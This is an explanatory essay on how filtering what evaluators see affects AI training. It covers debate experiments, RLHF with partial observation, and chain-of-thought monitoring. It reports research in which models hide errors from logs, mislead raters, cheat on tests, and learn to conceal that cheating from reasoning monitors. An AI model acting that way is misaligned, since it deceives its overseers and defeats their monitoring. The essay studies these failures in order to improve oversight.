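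Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that, instead of choosing a single standard, a designer could collect separate sets of ratings under different questions and let the algorithm learn from all of them. In their lottery ticket example, someone who judges by results will say that winning is better than losing, while someone who judges by decisions will say that buying the ticket was a mistake. Both are correct, and together their answers give the algorithm more information about what people want than either does alone.

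## Letting opposed AI systems choose what the judge sees

In the Curie example, an assistant could make a false sentence look well supported by quoting two true passages and leaving out the one about 1911. A second assistant, rewarded for getting the sentence rejected, would quote the missing passage, and the rater would then see all three. AI debate relies on this rivalry. Two AI systems each select information for their own side, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them. Although both systems skew what the judge sees, the designer hopes the contest will lead the judge to the truth, even when nobody running it knows the answer.

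### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the debater that gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and each debater is trained to win.

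In one example debate, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather, because the debaters pursue a single line of argument. A debater who abandons that line for a new answer should lose.

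The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honest selection beats dishonest selection whenever a capable opponent can reply, and systems trained to win will learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether the claim holds in a given setting, but they illustrate how it could with an example about counting primes. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,600 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but can ask how many there are in each half of the range. The debater's two figures must add up to 78,600, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent points it out. The debater must then split that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

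Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could answer any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in many board games. They treat this result as an analogy, because real debaters are imperfect and human judges make mistakes.

### The image experiment

The researchers tried the method on pictures of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole picture. The judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few bright pixels, saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had four or six. Neither could lie about a pixel, so the dishonest debater could only skew what the judge saw by choosing which pixels to reveal.

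| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, lie can change | Honest debater wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| Six | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The researchers emphasise the last column, in which the dishonest debater had to name its false digit before the first pixel. The honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies for the image to count as a win, but the judge compared only two digits at a time. The judge chose from all ten digits both when it saw random pixels and when the dishonest debater could change its lie, so the middle column gives a fairer comparison with random pixels. The gain there is 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six.

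Most of the successful lies in the last column involved the digits 8 and 9. For example, a lying debater could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest debater couldn't refute a false 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright. The rule applied equally to both debaters and every digit, but it excluded the evidence that would have exposed one kind of lie.

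Ordinary networks classify more than 97 per cent of these digits correctly when they see the whole picture. The contest recovered much of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing it, but the judge would have done better with the whole picture. The researchers withheld it because they wanted to study systems more capable than their judges, and in 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks. They gave the competing systems more information than the judge instead, which they describe as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

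### Why later judges could not read the text

Later experiments did the same with short stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from it, and the judge could question them. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on questions from the same collection. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who had neither the story nor a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

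Hiding the story did not help any of these judges. In tests by the question set's creators, people who could read the stories without a time limit answered about 93 per cent of the questions correctly, although the mix of questions was different. The experiments show that two opposed advocates can supply much of the information that a judge lacks. They would support withholding the story only if judges who could read it had done worse.

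The available evidence suggests the opposite. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) contrasts the Michael result with earlier experiments in which judges could read the story for a short time and debate didn't significantly help them. The debates also differed in length and in whether judges could ask questions, so access to the story may not be the only reason the results differed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) cite further work in which debate helped less when judges could see the passage. They infer that part of the original gain came from debaters finding the relevant evidence rather than from judges checking it better.

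Giving a judge more information therefore only partly makes up for weaker reasoning. A debater can settle a dispute about what a character said by quoting the line, but a judge who can see every line of a proof may still be unable to tell whether it is valid. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weaker AI judges on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judges lacked ability rather than access to a text. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

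### Debates with nothing hidden

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out why this approach succeeds in some cases and fails in others. In their experiments, one AI model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a second instance of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with only the solver's defence. The critic made no clear difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions. Where the critic helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones.

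The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings with no benefit, judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings suggest this rule but are too few to establish it. They also found that further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable benefit. Since the critic was free to agree with the solver, most of the benefit seems to have come from a second opinion rather than a contest between opposed advocates.

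In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges without giving the debaters a private text. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued over little-known developments in science and technology, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among judges who read a debate. Among judges with a single AI adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within what chance could produce.

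This is better evidence for debate than the story experiments, because the judges really were ignorant of the subject. The benefit is less impressive. Judges in the debate group began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and finished less than eight points above it. The other group started ten points higher, so the groups' final scores differ by only nine points even though their changes differ by nearly nineteen. Results with AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant.

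### Arguments for both answers from an AI that is usually right

Consultancy is easy to beat, because a judge who always sides with the consultant will be right only half the time. Real assistants are usually right, and people know it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, then questioned an OpenAI model that they knew was usually right. The model's answer was correct on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers.

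Those who had read both arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others. The planned tests found no significant benefit, and a participant who simply accepted the model's answers would have scored 75 per cent. Similarly, in the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, raters who saw two opposing cases did no better than raters working alone.

The arguments did make people less deferential. After talking to the model, participants who hadn't seen the arguments multiplied their odds that its answer was right by about five on average, and those who had seen them by about three. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Recchia and colleagues also found that the arguments improved accuracy on the questions where the model was wrong, which are the ones where an overseer most needs help. If accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the overall difference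 of four points implies a gain of about sixteen points on these. Because the analysis was unplanned, another experiment needs to confirm the improvement.

Participants who saw both arguments were less well calibrated than the other group. Their average Brier score, which measures the squared gap between stated probabilities and the truth, was 0.376 against 0.329 (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other group's more confident trust in the model, which was right three times in four. With a less reliable model, the same confidence would have given that group a worse score. A designer who chose between the displays on calibration alone would therefore favour the one that led people to defer to this particular model.

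The second experiment gave people far more information. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read a long answer from GPT-4 and then spent about twenty minutes researching online. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to check. Experts thought that whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one item on the list was likely to lead towards the right answer. Yet accuracy was 73 per cent with the list and 74 per cent without it, and GPT-4 by itself was again right 75 per cent of the time. Both groups had read GPT-4's confident case for one side before they searched the web, and they grew more confident in its answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

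### When opposed slants cancel

Suppose a judge who saw all the evidence would give the true answer a 70 per cent probability. If the honest debater's selection of evidence doubles the judge's odds on that answer and the dishonest debater's selection halves them, the two slants cancel out and the judge stays at 70 per cent. If the dishonest debater is more skilful and cuts the odds to a quarter, the judge falls to 54 per cent. If the honest debater is more skilful by the same margin, the judge rises to 82 per cent. Debate therefore improves on showing the judge all the evidence only if the honest side has an advantage, which is Irving and colleagues' central claim.

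A judge can also learn from what an opponent chooses not to reveal. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If one player says that a certain pixel is green and the other doesn't reveal it to prove her wrong, the judge can infer that it is green without seeing it. A rater reading one assistant's selection can't draw that conclusion, because nobody had a reason to expose a false claim. The inference is less reliable when the opponent is weak and may miss the lie.

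Unequal skill does influence human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. This shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The researchers had kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt would probably have a smaller effect. They also never had both sides use a technique in the same debate, so the study did not test whether the effects would offset each other.

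Designers usually try to equalise skill by having one model play both sides, but this doesn't make the two cases equally persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater assigned the true answer may not believe it. If the model is mistaken about a question, it will argue the false side better, and the debate would then no longer protect the judge.

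One role can also be easier than the other. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic who tried to convince a weaker judge that the solution was wrong. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words fixed this, although the solver's solutions had no such limit. With the limit, solvers trained through debate reached 74.7 per cent accuracy and stayed near it. Solvers trained by the judge alone peaked at 72.6 per cent and then got worse as they learned to fool the judge. The word limit filtered what the judge saw and made the contest more even, but Kenton and colleagues note that it also stops critics from explaining subtle errors properly.

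Debaters can't help a judge who is unable to check what they say, even if they are evenly matched. The pixels in the image game were certain to be genuine. But when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Software that checks each quotation against its source, as GopherCite's does, would prevent invented quotations. It wouldn't prevent what Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called obfuscated arguments in 2020, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument so long and complicated that the honest one can't find a short refutation. The method for counting primes works because any false total must contain a false part that the opponent can find. Irving and colleagues give a case where this fails. A debater simulating a random process can choose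 each chance event so that every step looks plausible and the opponent has no single false step to point to, although the outcome as a whole is extremely unlikely.

The truth may also be harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train a critic on two separate tasks. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Carro and colleagues saw a related pattern when three copies of one AI model discussed a debate they had all read. A copy that alone held the correct view gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong view gave it up 18 per cent of the time. The pattern reversed when the panel combined different models. With three judges, that reversal could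 be due to chance, but mixed panels of seven gave clearer evidence of it.

Opposed debaters also have no reason to correct a slant that doesn't affect who wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Suppose two systems debate whether a piece of software is safe to release, and the honest side could win with any of several true arguments. It could always choose the ones that make a certain supplier look careless. Its opponent gains nothing by objecting, and the judge reaches the right verdict on the software while forming a one-sided opinion of the supplier. In the paper's model, a debater can lean each statement slightly, within the margin of error that the rules allow. Each statement reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent should also look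 for a lean that persists across rounds, which reduces the room for this tactic but gives the judge more to check. A designer who tested the debate only by comparing its verdicts with known answers would miss the problem, because the verdicts would be correct.

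## How training exploits what evaluators cannot see

A debater can slant every statement against a careless-looking supplier because its reward doesn't depend on the slant. The same problem arises wherever developers train a system on evaluators' judgements, which can reflect only what the evaluators saw. If a filter hides part of what the system did, bad behaviour in that part doesn't reduce the system's reward. This is the main argument against filtering, and it applies even to a filter that makes raters more accurate when they first use it.

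Hidden misbehaviour often scores higher than honest work. Suppose raters see a coding agent's summary of its work but not its tool logs. An agent that skips the tests and reports a pass produces the same summary as one that ran the tests and passed, and a more favourable one than an agent that ran them and found a fault. Training then pushes the agent towards skipping the tests, although nobody rewarded skipping itself.

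### Judging an agent from its log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this argument into mathematics. The standard theory of RLHF assumes that a rater compares two complete records of behaviour, and that her choices follow the formula reward models use, with the true value of each record, G, in place of the score. Given enough comparisons, a developer could work backwards from her choices to G, apart from a constant that makes no difference to which behaviour is best. Lang and colleagues changed one assumption. Their rater sees only an observation o, such as a log, and forms a belief about what really happened, s. She judges the log by the average value of the possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks they are:

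apparent value of o = Σₛ B(s given o) · G(s)

The training software still treats the evaluator's comparisons as if she had seen everything. It therefore learns the apparent value and, with unlimited comparisons, selects whatever behaviour looks best to her on average.

Their main example is an agent that installs software in two steps while a rater reads the log. Suppose the first step is worth 1 point and always works. The second works half the time, adding 10 points if it succeeds and subtracting 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a failure hidden this way subtracts 6 points instead of 5. The log then mentions only the first step, as it would if the agent had stopped there. The rater thinks the two explanations are equally likely, so she values such a log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5.

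| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first step | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the second step and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second step and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the last row. The rater suspects that half of all silent logs hide a failure, but she still rates a suspected failure above a certain one, which she values at −4. Training would stop favouring hidden errors only if she suspected that more than five in six silent logs hid a failure. When Lang and colleagues simulated the example with an artificial rater, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the point the formula predicted.

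The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, because her judgements would then be correct on average. But training keeps changing the agent's behaviour. Her even odds might be right for the initial agent and badly wrong a few thousand updates later, when every silent log comes from a failed run.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

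Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes in each direction separately. The overestimation error is the amount by which a record's apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the reverse. Averaged over everything the agent does, they satisfy a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Hiding errors has a true value of 3 and an overestimation error of 1.5, which gives the 4.5 in the table. Stopping after the first step has a true value of 1 and an underestimation error of 3, which gives −2.

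An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the truly best behaviour, it increases both the overestimation error and its own apparent value. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the underestimation error but gives up true value to make that better impression. The paper proves that if RLHF selects behaviour that isn't truly best, and would not have selected the truly best behaviour, the result must show at least one of these. This follows from the identity. The selected behaviour looks better than the best one but is worth less, so the gap between apparent and true value must be larger, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

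Making the rater more suspicious can replace one failure with the other. Suppose she now suspects that nine in ten silent logs hide a failure, and the second step works only one time in ten. The agent should stop after the first step, for a value of 1, but stopping leaves a silent log, which she values at −4.4. Trying the second step with full logging is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly, so training selects it. Because she rates even a logged failure above an honest decision to stop, the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail and does 3.5 points worse on average than if it had stopped.

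More information can also make training go wrong when the agent decides how much to supply. In another of the paper's examples, the log mentions the second step only if it fails, unless the agent switches on a detailed log that proves success. The user would rather not have to read the detailed log. Suppose that success now adds 5 points, failure subtracts 1, the detailed log subtracts 1 whenever the step succeeds, and the step again works half the time. The agent does best by trying the second step without the detailed log, which averages 3 points. It averages 2.5 with the detailed log and gets 1 if it stops early.

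A rater who thinks that only one silent log in ten means a quiet success will prefer the detailed log. She is right about what happened, but training has made her more certain in a way that leaves the user worse off. If she thinks that nine silent logs in ten mean success, the agent can stop after the first step and still get credit, which is both deceptive inflation and overjustification. The formulas imply that training would not favour the quiet attempt at any level of trust, because trying sometimes leaves an error in the log and not trying never does. A developer who responds to a blind spot by asking the agent to report more may therefore get an agent that is good at reporting but not necessarily at the task. It would be safer to have software outside the agent's control record each success in a single line.

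### Raters who approved more wrong answers

These examples are deliberately small and represent raters with equations. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in human raters. They used two different reward models to train Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They also trained a small coding model to solve programming problems. Then 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to check each answer against the passage, and 10 students who could program in Python had ten minutes to check each program. The raters earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

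| Task | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after RLHF, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The raters had not stopped trying, since they still used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

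The programming task shows how training can lead a model to make errors that raters' tests miss. Raters in a pilot study tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple cases, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, its faulty programs often passed every test the raters wrote. They were also harder to read, so raters relied on those tests even more. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full test set and the original model's passed 58.3 per cent, yet the original's was the one that failed the rater's first test. When the researchers instead rewarded models for outputs that were actually correct, the outputs improved, and the wrong ones fooled raters far less often.

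A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passages. The model in training was given only the opening of each one, and GPT-4o judged that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases this wasn't enough to determine the answer. A model in that position can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, but used the newer Llama 3.1, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it didn't fall as the reward rose.

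The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article, and that many companies also cut long texts during training. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither choice.

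The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it strengthens the case against filtering. The model learned almost nothing about the right answers when trained with the text withheld, and a great deal once it was restored. Because the researchers restored the text to the reward model and the trained model together, the rerun can't separate the effect of withholding it from each. They also didn't repeat the human study, test the other reward model or retrain the programming model, though they found that about 30 per cent of the programming problems had been cut short too.

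Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has had this effect in products trained on users' ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence. After RLHF on a shopping task, more than 80 per cent of responses got the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48 per cent. All four kinds of misleading language that the paper tracks also became more common, including paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. On political questions, paltering rose by about 4 per cent and weasel words by about 10. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect fairly well but not its size, especially for current systems, since the newest model in the dispute over Wen's results dates from 2024.

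### Showing raters the consequences

One remedy is to give evaluators the information that the system would otherwise control. Liang and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which evaluators see a simulated purchase before they give a rating. An exaggeration can still influence the customer's decision, but it doesn't change the evidence she later uses to judge that decision.

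The researchers then tested chatbots trained with and without this method on 200 people recruited online. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to get the facts from a chatbot. After deciding what, if anything, to buy, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

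| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True outcome score (1 is best, −1 is worst) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the top row would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Training with hindsight also helped beyond shopping. A model trained this way on the shopping task alone scored 0.50 on a set of tests for invented facts, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after ordinary RLHF.

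RLHS needs consequences that a program can simulate, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture long chains of cause and effect. The feedback also misses any outcome the simulation doesn't reveal. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If training feedback worked the same way, a chatbot could talk customers out of good purchases without lowering its ratings. The developer also has to keep the conversation out of the simulation's input. If the input included the chatbot's claims, the simulation might treat them as true, and training would again reward exaggeration.

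### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Another remedy is to change how training interprets the feedback without changing what evaluators are shown. When raters approved of a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object, they thought they were approving of a grasp. If the developer had known this, it could have rewarded grasping instead of the hand's actual movement.

Lang and Forré (2025) developed the theory of this approach in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that a rater judges behaviour by a list of features, such as "the installation failed" or "the agent hid an error". Each feature has a value to her, and what she sees leads her to believe that it is present to some extent. Her verdict is the sum of the values, weighted by those beliefs. A developer who knows the beliefs and the verdicts can try to solve for the values.

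Take the rater who thinks a silent log equally likely to mean that the agent stopped early or that it hid a failure. She scores it −2. This gives the developer one equation with two unknowns:

0.5 × (stopped early) + 0.5 × (hid a failure) = −2

The values 1 and −5 fit, but so do −5 and 1, which would teach the agent to hide failures. The developer can resolve this ambiguity with a second kind of log. Suppose other details in that log make the evaluator 90 per cent sure that the agent stopped early, and she scores it 0.4. Only 1 and −5 fit both scores, so the developer now knows how she values hidden failures, even though she could not be certain of one from either log. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across what she sees to leave no such ambiguity.

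Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about values, so long as no ambiguity remains. If the rater had really suspected the first log at 60 per cent instead of 50, she would have scored it −2.6, and the developer would have valued hidden failures at −6.35 instead of −5. That value is wrong, but it still leads the agent to avoid them. The researchers also tested belief modelling in four versions of their installation examples. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three. In one of those three, the feedback still left the answer open according to the theory, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

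Both papers used artificial raters, whose beliefs were known. No developer has a complete list of the features a real rater cares about, let alone knows how strongly she suspects each one is present. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement by letting the developer's model use different features, provided it can represent every set of values and verdicts that the rater's own model could produce. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already encode most of what people notice. They haven't tested this on people, and it would make the developer's understanding of raters depend on another AI system.

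### A filter fixed in advance and checked

A defender of filtering can answer that a careful developer would avoid these problems by choosing the filter before training, applying it to every output in the same way, and having evaluators judge a sample with full information. On this view, if the verdicts with and without the filter agree, the filter is hiding nothing important.

The reply works when the system can't use the hidden material to its advantage. For example, a model can't conceal misbehaviour in its name, so hiding the name from raters is safe in this respect. The argument also doesn't count against hiding an assistant's verdict in a fact-checking interface, if the assistant is a separate program and the model in training wrote only the sentence that raters are checking. The argument does apply to hidden tool logs, unread sources and a model's chain of thought. Some developers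 deliberately keep the chain of thought from graders because of how grading would affect the reasoning.

For material of that kind, a check before training measures the filter on the wrong outputs. Suppose one answer in a thousand conceals a fault that raters can't see through the filter. A check of 500 answers would miss the problem entirely about 61 per cent of the time, and even if it found a case, the fault would look too rare to matter. Training can then make it common. At the optimum of RLHF with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the odds of one kind of output against another change by this rule:

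new odds = old odds × e^(difference in score ÷ weight of the penalty)

If concealing the fault raises the score by five times the weight of the penalty, the odds of concealment rise by a factor of 148, and about 13 per cent of answers now conceal a fault. The filter hasn't changed, and the original check was done honestly. Repeating the check on 500 new answers would find about 65 cases, so a developer who keeps checking throughout training can catch this failure.

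Catching concealment removes the incentive for it only if the results of the checks affect the reward. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing feedback based on full observation, which takes more work to collect, with easier feedback based on partial observation. In the first installation example, a hidden failure scores −2 if nobody checks and −5 if somebody does, while an openly logged failure scores −4. If training averages these scores, hiding errors scores better than logging them until the developer checks two thirds of the cases, and by then the filter saves little work. A heavier penalty reduces the number of checks needed. If detected concealment scored −42, checking 5 per cent of cases would be enough.

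This calculation assumes that training can penalise concealment specifically. A reward model that receives only the filtered log can't distinguish a hidden failure from an early stop, so it will lower the score of every log with no entry for the second step. Agents that were right to stop will then have a reason to attempt that step just to log it.

Checkers who see the complete record also need enough time to read it. Wen and colleagues' raters had the entire passage, but three minutes wasn't long enough to read it properly, and after RLHF they approved about two thirds of the wrong answers. If a developer gives its checkers the complete record but the same deadline as the evaluators who saw the filtered one, the checkers may well reach the same verdicts because they have missed the same faults.

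## Why graders are kept from reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought from the graders that set rewards, even though it is a very informative part of the record and training gives a system no incentive to improve conduct its evaluators can't see. Monitors can still read the chain of thought, because their findings don't change the model's reward.

Most filters are meant to help a fallible evaluator, such as a rater who trusts an assistant too much. Hiding a model's reasoning from its grader is meant to keep that reasoning informative, so it would make sense even if the grader never misread anything.

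*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) explains why a model's reasoning is informative. Training strengthens whatever text helps a model reach a high-scoring answer, and because models first learn from human writing, that text is usually readable. Writing that a task looks hard and that it could skip some tests makes a model more likely to skip them, so the plan tends to appear in the reasoning before the model acts on it.

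Suppose a coding agent scores 1 when its program passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Honest work passes three times in ten, and cheating always passes. One grader sees only the test results. Another also reads the reasoning, understands all of it, and gives 0 to any run whose reasoning mentions cheating.

| What the agent does | Average score, results only | Average score, results and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
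| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

Suppose also that 95 in every 100 cheating runs mention the cheating at first. The results-only grader gives cheating runs the same score whether or not they mention it, so the reward doesn't discourage mentioning it. The grader that reads the reasoning scores silent cheating a full point higher. If that point is again five times the weight of the drift penalty, the odds of a mention fall by a factor of 148, and only about 11 cheating runs in 100 still mention it. Even though the grader reads the reasoning correctly, a monitor that relies on the same text will now miss almost nine cheating runs in ten.

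### Adding a monitor to the reward

Baker and colleagues first used a monitor that had no effect on the reward. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, monitored a much more capable model as it trained on coding tasks. The stronger model found two ways to pass tests without doing the work, and these spread to nearly every task. The monitor caught 95 per cent of these cheats when it saw the model's reasoning and actions, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions and final outputs. Seeing the reasoning didn't cause many more false alarms. About 77 per cent of alarms matched one of the two cheats when the monitor saw the reasoning, compared with 81 per cent when it didn't, and some of the remaining alarms may have been about other misbehaviour.

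The researchers then trained a less capable agent on tasks where software could detect cheating. With an ordinary reward, the agent cheated more and more, but by halfway through training a monitor that read only its reasoning caught almost every case. In a second run, the agent earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor raised no alarm. This agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less overall, but it still cheated at a significant rate. Its reasoning before a cheat now looked like ordinary work on the problem, and the share of cheats that the monitor caught fell almost to zero.

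Light training against the monitor was beneficial. To compare the two agents fairly, the researchers let each one attempt a task up to 32 times and accepted the first attempt that the monitor did not flag. For about the first quarter of training, the agent with graded reasoning had more honest solutions accepted than the other agent did, and no more cheats. After that, its accepted cheats rose quickly, while the other agent's stayed rare. By the middle of training, the agent with ungraded reasoning often used all 32 attempts without producing one that passed, which is inconvenient but safer than accepting a concealed cheat.

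A developer could take the early benefit and stop in time if it knew when concealment began. Baker and colleagues knew because they designed the tasks so they could count cheats without the monitor. On ordinary tasks, fewer alarms could mean that the agent has stopped cheating, or that it still cheats but no longer mentions it.

The experiment exaggerates how easily an agent can escape notice, because the monitor was shown none of the agent's actions and would probably have caught such simple cheats if it had been. More complicated cheats may also be hard to carry out without written planning, but Baker and colleagues expect more capable models to need less of it.

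### What a grader misses

The drawback of hiding the reasoning is that a grader may reward a good-looking result that the agent reached by bad means. Tests of monitors give some idea of how serious this drawback is. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports tests in 24 environments. In almost all the settings studied, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and final outputs.

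The underlying paper, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores each monitor as follows:

score = share of real cases it catches × share of harmless cases it clears

On this measure, a monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because, if one run in a hundred contains misbehaviour, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99 per cent accurate. On this measure it scores 0. GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, got middling scores when it saw only actions and answers, much higher scores when it saw only the reasoning, and the highest scores when it saw everything.

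A grader that sees only results and actions is in the weakest of these positions. If it caught the two coding cheats at the same rate as Baker and colleagues' action-only monitor, it would reward 40 of every 100 cheating attempts. A grader that also read the reasoning would at first reward only 5, but that number would rise as training favoured reasoning that concealed the cheating.

Developers can use the monitor to deal with what the grader misses. When OpenAI's researchers noticed the two cheats, they fixed the faults in the tasks that had made them possible, and cheating fell quickly without any need to penalise the agent's reasoning.

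Baker and colleagues acknowledge that repairs can still slightly favour concealment. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 cheats and researchers make those 95 impossible, the monitor can't detect any of the 5 that remain, and further training may make them more common. Baker and colleagues hadn't found evidence of this effect. It should be much weaker than the effect of a reward, because a reward adjusts the model after every batch of attempts, while a repair changes only the tasks that someone has examined.

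### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

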